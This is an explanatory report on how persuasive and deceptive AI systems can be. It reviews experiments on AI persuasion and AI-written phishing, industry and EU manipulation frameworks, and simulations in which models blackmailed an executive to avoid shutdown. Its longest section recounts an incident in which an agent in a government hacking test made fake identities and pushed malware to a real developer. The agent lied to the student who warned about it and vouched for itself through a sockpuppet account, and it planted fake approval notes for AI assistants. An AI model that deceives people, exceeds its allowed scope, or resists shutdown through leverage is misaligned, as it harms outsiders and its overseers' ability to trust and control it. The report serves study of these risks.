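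The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are less gullible than commonly believed. They check new claims against what they already believe and look for reasons to trust the source, so most propaganda and advertising achieves little. His argument fits the evidence on persuasion better than the evidence on deception. Someone who reads a political advertisement knows it is trying to influence them, but an employee who gets a phishing email about a change in holiday policy usually has no such warning.

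A reader of Datawitch's account offered a different comparison, to prisoners, who have every reason to talk their guards into releasing them and years to try, but almost never succeed. Another reader objected that prisoners do escape, but gave examples of prisoners slipping away from an escort, which isn't persuasion. The comparison is good but limited, because guards do sometimes smuggle in phones or drugs for inmates. The prison record therefore suggests that refusing one dramatic request is much easier than refusing every small one.

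On the other side, Yudkowsky argues that when a person can't imagine a persuasive argument, this shows only that they haven't found one yet. He is right that this doesn't prove such an argument impossible, but his point gives no reason to think that one exists for everybody. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. He gave no evidence, and his company sells the technology.

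A better reply is that an AI could gain an advantage with ordinary words. It could tailor what it says to each person, draw on more facts than any human can remember, and keep going without getting tired. Human persuaders also tailor their messages, cite facts and persist, but each of them can manage only a few targets at a time. If persuasion has a natural ceiling, an AI could still work close to it with everyone it talks to.

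For many requests, the limit on persuasive skill hardly matters. Hofling's caller succeeded with nearly every nurse, so a better persuader could hardly have improved on him. Superhuman skill would make the most difference with targets who have been warned, know the stakes and have firmly decided to refuse, which is the situation Yudkowsky designed his game to represent. The existing evidence from that game favours the sceptics, since gatekeepers seem to win most of the time. But all of that evidence comes from human players, so it can't settle what a much more capable AI would do.

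The dispute over how persuasive AI could become matters mainly for choosing defences. If AI persuasion stays near the human level, measures that work against human attackers, such as requiring a second approver with separate information, should also work fairly well against AI. If it far exceeds that level, an AI that could persuade one careful approver might also persuade the second, and organisations would have to give people fewer decisions that an AI could influence.

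### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

Google DeepMind tests its AI models for several dangers, including manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

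In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory" and described how it studies manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI, an AI instructed to steer them, or an AI without explicit instructions to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them. The company measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, which is useful because the argument in premises depends on both.

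Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026, the newest listed as of July) places harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyber attacks and weapons. The main worry is therefore a person who uses a model to influence many other people, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a model that influences its own guards. Because manipulation is classed as misuse, when a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires safeguards on its use to be adequate before an external release, but not before the company's own staff use it.

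The framework covers models that might work against their operators in a separate section on misalignment, which does apply to high-risk internal use. That section has a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, calls this perhaps the most important of the new thresholds to get right, but finds its definition "notably vague". The reviewer also complains that the framework does not say when outside experts would be involved. The ability to manipulate operators would surely help a model undermine human control, so the two sections should probably refer to each other more.

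The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. In August 2024, the company rated GPT-4o as a medium risk in that category. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with the problem in other ways, including rules on how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

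OpenAI has some reason to handle persuasion through usage rules instead of measuring it as a severe risk. Its framework concentrates on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is hard to tell what persuasion score would show that a model could cause such harm. Usage rules are also a sensible response to a customer who wants to run a propaganda campaign. But they apply only to customers, so they don't prevent a misaligned model from persuading an engineer to widen its permissions. OpenAI could still catch this through its work on misalignment, but without measuring persuasion as a severe risk, it may take longer to notice that a model has become unusually persuasive.

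Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That ban targets particular products and practices. For the most capable general-purpose models, a code of practice published in July 2025 lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

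The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against such models since August 2026. OpenAI signed the code, which committed it to assessing a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months before the code appeared. According to the GovAI reviewer, OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations in Europe and California, while Google DeepMind seems to rely on a single framework. The code also puts manipulation and loss of control in separate categories, much as Google does, although an AI that talked an operator into giving it more access would belong in both.

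## How well do AI systems persuade and deceive people in experiments?

In every AI-box game a human played the AI, so the games were only weak evidence of what a real system might do. Researchers have since tested AI models on tens of thousands of people, in debates, quizzes, political conversations and simulated phishing. The models have often matched or beaten human persuaders, though mostly at tasks where participants had little to lose.

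In a widely discussed 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model argued for the truth, and the experiment did not compare it with human persuaders. Later experiments have compared models with people and asked them to argue for false claims too.

### Debates and quizzes

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 ten-minute online debates involving 900 people. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, and had to argue for or against a proposition, such as making students wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5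 before the debate and straight afterwards.

With those personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant ending up closer to its side by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who had none, with a wide plausible range of 26 to 161 per cent. This means that when GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better about 64 per cent of the time. The average difference was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

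This experiment can't establish that the personal details caused GPT-4's advantage over humans, although many people took it as proof that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error, but the advantage over humans stands.

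Debating may also have been a poor way to change minds. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. About three-quarters of those who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, and participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved towards its view more than those who thought it was human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Either way, these results give no sign that recognising an AI protects people from its arguments.

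The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by paying persuaders when they succeeded and quiz takers for correct answers. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might be unhelpful.

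| Share of questions answered correctly | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the paid humans' arguments did. When Claude recommended a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time, but Claude did not cause all of those errors, since people working alone got 30 per cent of the questions wrong.

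Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. The gap narrowed by about a point with each further question, which would leave it at about four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice less often afterwards, but they didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way. So people can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them, but only if they sometimes know enough to notice that it is wrong.

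Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, against the human persuaders from the first experiment. DeepSeek was no more persuasive than the humans overall, but it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the humans, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". The researchers cautiously suggest that this confidence explains part of Claude's success.

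*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates and the first quiz. It found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve results it combined came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. The results also varied too much for the average to be a good guide to what a particular model will do.

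### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

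In the average condition, the model moved opinion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive when people talked to it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A lasting shift of three or four points is small for one person but could matter in a close election.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

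| Change | Extra effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.5 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

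A model's size mattered less than how its developers trained it and what they told it to do. Choosing among candidate replies made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an attacker might not need access to a leading company's best system.

Giving the models information about the person helped very little, even though people usually worry about tailored arguments. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling the models to give facts worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

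Many of those claims were wrong. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of them as accurate across all conversations, but the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes, and the listener can't tell which claims are wrong.

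Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, that is about one claim every 25 seconds, too fast for a person to check.

The researchers point out that people may not sit through such conversations outside a paid survey. That is a serious limit on political persuasion, but it matters less at work, where an employee who uses an AI system may have to read its explanations every day.

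### Phishing written by AI

Personal details can matter more in phishing than in political argument, because they make the sender seem genuine. Finding these details used to take a person's time, so attackers reserved spear phishing for valuable targets. An AI agent can research each target and write the message.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested AI-generated phishing emails on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails, 54 per cent for both emails written by human experts and fully automated ones, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had improved. The AI gathered accurate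 and useful information about 88 per cent of the targets.

The experiment shows that automated spear phishing could work well in 2024. It is weak evidence that AI had caught up with human experts, although people often cite it as proof. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version and reports the same trial, despite its later date.

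A much larger trial found a clear gap between AI and a human expert. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing messages to 7,741 staff of a German university. Their program searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored message, such as a conference invitation. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

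| Type of email | Emails delivered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by the researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Same for everyone, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Same for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0 per cent for the AI-tailored emails because it counts those that never arrived, which it leaves out for the other groups.)

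Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly tripled the failure rate. That probably overstates the benefit, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who may click less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information online, and failure rates in those smaller groups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Compared with those rates, tailoring seems to have somewhat less than doubled the failure rate.

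People with the most material online clicked on the AI's emails about half as often as the others. When the program had a lot of material, it tended to paraphrase and stray from the subject, but with only a few facts, it wrote short, specific messages. The people with the most material may also have been more careful in general, though they were only slightly less likely to click on generic emails.

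The AI's main advantage was cost. Each tailored email cost about 3 cents in searches and computing, or about 30 cents per click. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, or nearly half an hour of expert work per click. An attacker who needs only one employee to click would usually do better with thousands of mediocre emails than with a hundred good ones.

These results are probably conservative. The university trains its staff regularly and had warned them that simulated phishing was coming. For privacy and realism, the researchers used small models that ran on their own equipment. They treat the expert's 24 per cent as an upper limit for better models, but there is no reason to think that an expert spending seven minutes on each target reached the limit of what is possible.

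The earlier trial also included staff from many kinds of university jobs, whereas *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) focused on one vulnerable group, older people. In this study, 108 older volunteers in California were sent 268 AI-written emails, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked. No group received emails written by people, so the study can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

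Accurate details seem to make phishing emails more persuasive only when they fit the target's work. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails written by GPT-4o with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds of a worker saying they would open the link rose by 28 per cent with each level, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were simulated phishing and only reported what they would do. Such reports are a poor guide to behaviour, as they were in the Dutch office-key experiments.

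### Ability and inclination

All these models were following instructions to persuade or deceive, so the results measure ability. Ability alone is reason to worry if a criminal gives the instructions. The argument about a misaligned AI also depends on how often a model would manipulate people without being asked.

Google DeepMind designed its manipulation tests to separate persuasion from deception. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used these tests on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave two versions of the model a hidden goal of steering people towards one option, but told only one to use manipulative tactics and told the other not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

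The researchers then counted responses containing at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used them in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. (Another AI model did the counting, after the researchers had checked it against human judgements.)

The model was not reliably more successful when it used more manipulative tactics. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did not do significantly better than the version that wasn't. On investments, both versions also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. The model did worst on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference, and neither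 version had a significant effect on what people then did.

Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor substitute for testing people, and a test in one setting may not apply to another. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. Akbulut and colleagues argue for treating manipulative tactics as a problem even when they fail, which may make sense in regulating AI, but someone estimating the danger to a bank or an AI company needs to know how often the tactics succeed.

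The 8.8 per cent figure shows how often Gemini chose manipulative tactics when researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to persuade the participant, not how often it would manipulate people in ordinary use. This setup is closer to the position of a misaligned AI than a direct order to manipulate is, but it didn't test whether a model would form such a goal by itself.

The best-known tests of whether AI systems are inclined to manipulate people used simulated people. In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which an AI agent handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from several other developers did so in most of theirs. Critics objected that the scenario practically gave the model the material for blackmail and left it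 few other ways to avoid shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the model's choices, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The simulations were good evidence that models could choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but not of how often they would do so in real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never made such threats, though it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

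That remark makes the improvement hard to interpret, since a model might behave better because its training has made it more honest or because it recognises the test. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, found the same problem in a broader set of simulations. They gave 11 models more than 1,000 scenarios involving deception, influence over people and similar risks, and let each model decide what to do instead of choosing from a list. The share of risky behaviour ranged from 14 to 73 per cent across models. Newer models did much better than older ones, but the researchers suspect that some had learned to recognise tests and adapt to them.

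The scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't show how often it occurs in normal work. No people took part, so the simulations can't show whether the deception would have fooled anyone. In the experiments with human participants, the models were told to persuade, so the results don't show how often models would try to do so unprompted. Multiplying the rate of deception in the simulations by the success rate in the human experiments would give a precise-looking number with no clear meaning.

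### What the measures miss

The outcomes in these experiments differ from one another, and all of them are a long way from a serious breach of duty.

| Experiment | What counted as success | What participants could lose | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | A changed rating | Nothing | Straight after the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer chosen | Part of a quiz reward | During the quiz |
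| Hackenburg and colleagues | A changed rating | Nothing | One month later, for some |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A changed rating, a petition or a payment | A small bonus | Same session |
| Czybik and colleagues | A click | Apparently, their account's security | When they clicked |

Someone whose support for a tax policy rises by ten points may never act on it. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the model made people more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to donate money. Similarly, an operator who came to think that an AI system deserved wider permissions would still have to request them, perhaps from a colleague who had not spoken to the system.

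The phishing trials are probably better evidence about security than the debates, because they measure real behaviour and an emailed link is close to what real attackers send. But a click is only the first step in most attacks. Some people who click never enter a password, and a phishing-resistant login protects many of those who do.

None of these experiments asked trained people to break an important rule when they knew the possible consequences. Some people would surely be more careful in that situation than participants were with a quiz question. But they may not think about the consequences if a request looks routine, as with the payments at Arup.

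The experiments also provide little evidence about long relationships. Political conversations ended after ten exchanges at most, and the quiz after ten questions. Claude's shrinking advantage in the quiz suggests that repeated contact can help people resist persuasion, but Claude was arguing for a wrong answer about half the time. An AI system that gave good advice for a year and then misled its operator once, in the manner of Jia Tan, would give the operator far less reason to become suspicious.

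## What happened when an AI agent tried to deceive real people?

In July 2026, an AI agent deceived strangers on the internet during a hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers had told the models in the persuasion experiments to persuade or deceive, but this agent had no such instruction. AISI disclosed the incident in its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

### The test

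To measure how well AI models can hack, AISI puts them in a cyber range, a simulated network, and asks them to find a protected piece of data. This exercise compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open access to the internet so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, to measure the most the models could do. The public can't get the models without these filters.

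In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the real internet. Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model with the same tendency as Mythos 5 would stay within the test for nine runs about one time in eight, so each model's lack of incidents is weak evidence that it is safer.

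Several of the 19 actions did not involve deceiving a person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed attack tools to the internet, as Mythos 5 did in four runs. One Mythos 5 agent publicly left account details and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, some of which found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so most of the incident's evidence about social engineering comes from a single run.

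### The attack, stage by stage

The agent began with research, as human attackers do. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code, for words connected with the test, and found a program whose developer had nothing to do with AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had seen in the test system's records. The agent mistook this coincidence for a link and concluded that infecting the program would give it control of a machine in the test. Unlike Stanley Rifkin, whose research had led him to people who could send the money he wanted, the agent was preparing to attack somebody who had nothing it needed.

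The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and, as a pretext, offered the developer a fix for a crash. The fix contained hidden malicious software. Maintainers often get offers of help from strangers, so this one looked normal.

According to AISI's timeline of the attack, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a post on Willison's software blog, the agent also emailed two maintainers under made-up identities and sent five file transfers. Some of the messages carried malicious files, and in others it tried to persuade the maintainers to accept the change. It also left messages for the AI assistants that many programmers use, including a fake notice that the change had already been approved.

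Then Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the change and posted a public warning that it contained malware. The agent argued with him, whereas a human caller would often hang up once somebody became suspicious. "I don't think your warning is fair," it replied (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It denied that the change downloaded or ran anything. It also rewrote the record of its code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, which contradicted its denial.

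The agent then used a second account to join the discussion, posing as a user of the program who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback. This was social proof, the tactic that drew the most clicks in the experiment with cheap restaurant meals. It had some effect on Demir too, who told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion once two people were disagreeing with him.

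Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Anthropic's own Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent briefly had access to that environment while he did so. Demir did not know that he was arguing with a machine. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said in the interview, which Carrier Management (2026) carried.

The agent's attempt did not succeed. It considered returning under a new identity, and Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that it stopped only when it had used up the text the test allowed. The maintainer later closed the proposed change, citing security. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

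AISI found out separately, on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people the agents had approached. They found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone.

### Why the agent did it

AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to finish a hard task and kept looking for ways to do it, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI made the task look even harder by mistakenly giving some agents on the more difficult range the instructions for the easier one. Those agents wrongly concluded that they could not succeed without going beyond the rules. This may well have encouraged the attack, but AISI can't confirm it, and agents with the right instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

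AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to leave outsiders alone. It says it had not been clear that models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions. A human security tester would be expected to know that strangers were off limits, even under the same vague instructions.

The agent was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, and it deceived outsiders whose approval it thought it needed. AISI found no attempt to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and the published accounts describe no attempt to deceive its staff. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared an AI that manipulates its operators to gain its freedom, so this incident is not an example of what they feared. It does bear on their premise that an AI with unintended goals would have reason to manipulate people, since an ordinary assigned goal was enough to lead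 this agent to deceive them.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

When AISI first published the case, it could not say whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI had seen only a summary of this reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model, which once refused to continue because the plans involved social engineering. AISI took the refusal as a sign that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal does suggest that the agent planned to deceive somebody, but the agent could have made the same plan for people it believed to be fictional.

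AISI researchers later got access to the agent's full reasoning and tried to find out what it would have done with better information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent offered its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

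With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. When it went on with the task instead, it continued or prepared an attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 runs. This large drop suggests that AISI's failure to explicitly prohibit attacks mattered. But the prohibition was in the agent's own notes, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how well it would have worked in the original instructions.

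Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it carry on. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it pointed out that the program came with a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, taking for granted that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect training had rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was poor, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

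Inattention may explain part of the behaviour too. Among the models that attacked in these simulations, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11 to 57 per cent. In many runs, then, the model never raised the question of harm, so it did not persuade itself that the attack was harmless. A direct question about harm would make it consider the issue, which could explain some of the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. Inattention doesn't explain the runs in which it read an instruction not to attack and attacked anyway.

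The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was limited to one run or one model. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
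| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures come from a situation designed to tempt the models, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The models are also hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its surroundings were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. That suspicion may explain some of their improvement, and the same is true of the improvement in the blackmail simulations.

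That doubt applies less to Mythos 5's reasons for stopping, because it rarely suspected such a test. When it did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly said the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. A more capable version of Mythos 5 with the same tendencies would presumably have met fewer obstacles.

All this work relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which may not be accurate, and covers only hacking challenges. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for independent review. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate four earlier incidents.

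### How surprising was it, and how close?

Some experts thought the attacks were a predictable result of AISI's choices. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worried that calling the AI rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, blamed the lack of monitoring.

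The setup largely explains the hacking. Social engineering is a standard way into a network, so it is unsurprising that an agent told to break into one would think of it. The setup explains less well why Mythos 5 carried on in the later simulations after reading that its target was a real outsider. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, argues that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem. The later tests partly support him, since six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged Mythos 5's behaviour in the incident severe.

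It is hard to believe that this incident was a publicity stunt, because a government body reported its own failure and a student with no connection to that body had argued with the agent in public. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions that a few commentators had wondered whether the AI companies' own disclosures that summer were publicity stunts.

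AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The main attack supports this view, since Demir was not responsible for the program, came across the change by chance and nearly talked himself out of his warning. The maintainer might have refused the change anyway, but nobody can know. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warns against relying on detection after the fact. AISI has since started building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

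The likely damage was smaller than the narrow margin suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues' examples indicate that people had downloaded each release of the program only a few times, so a successful attack would probably have reached few computers. The attack also would not have helped the agent, because the program had no connection to the test.

### Earlier cases

Socket's *UK Cyber Test* quotes AISI as saying the incident was the first time it had seen unprompted "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person. The Record notes that other AI agents had broken into real systems during tests that summer but had not tried to deceive people.

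OpenAI reported an earlier, milder case in 2023. During a safety test, GPT-4 asked a hired online worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had helped set up the exchange, so GPT-4 did much less on its own than Mythos 5.

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him by name. This happened outside any test. The agent used open pressure more than deception, and the maintainer did not give in.

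### Comparison with XZ Utils

The July attack looks like a shorter version of the attack on XZ Utils. In both cases, the attacker offered a volunteer free help, hid malicious code in it, and apparently used invented people to make accepting the help seem reasonable.

| | XZ Utils | Mythos 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Well over two years | 34 hours |
| Useful work beforehand | Many harmless contributions | None reported |
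| Role of the other identities | To complain about delays and press for a new maintainer | To contradict a warning and vouch for the code |
| What the attacker wanted | Secret access to computers running Linux | The answer to a test |
| Who noticed | A developer investigating slow logins | A student who read the proposed change |
| Outcome | Malicious code in published releases | The maintainer refused the change |

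Patience made the biggest practical difference. Jia Tan had earned the maintainer's trust and the right to publish releases before adding the backdoor. The script that activated it never appeared in the public code, and open review failed to stop it. The agent had no reputation and needed someone's approval, so anyone could examine its code, and open review worked.

The test limited how much text the agent could produce, so it could not have spent two years building a reputation even if it had planned to. Its haste therefore doesn't prove that AI agents are inherently impatient. It is harder to blame the test for the agent's choosing the wrong target, giving contradictory excuses and continuing to argue after someone had exposed it. A skilled human attacker would probably have avoided most of these mistakes.

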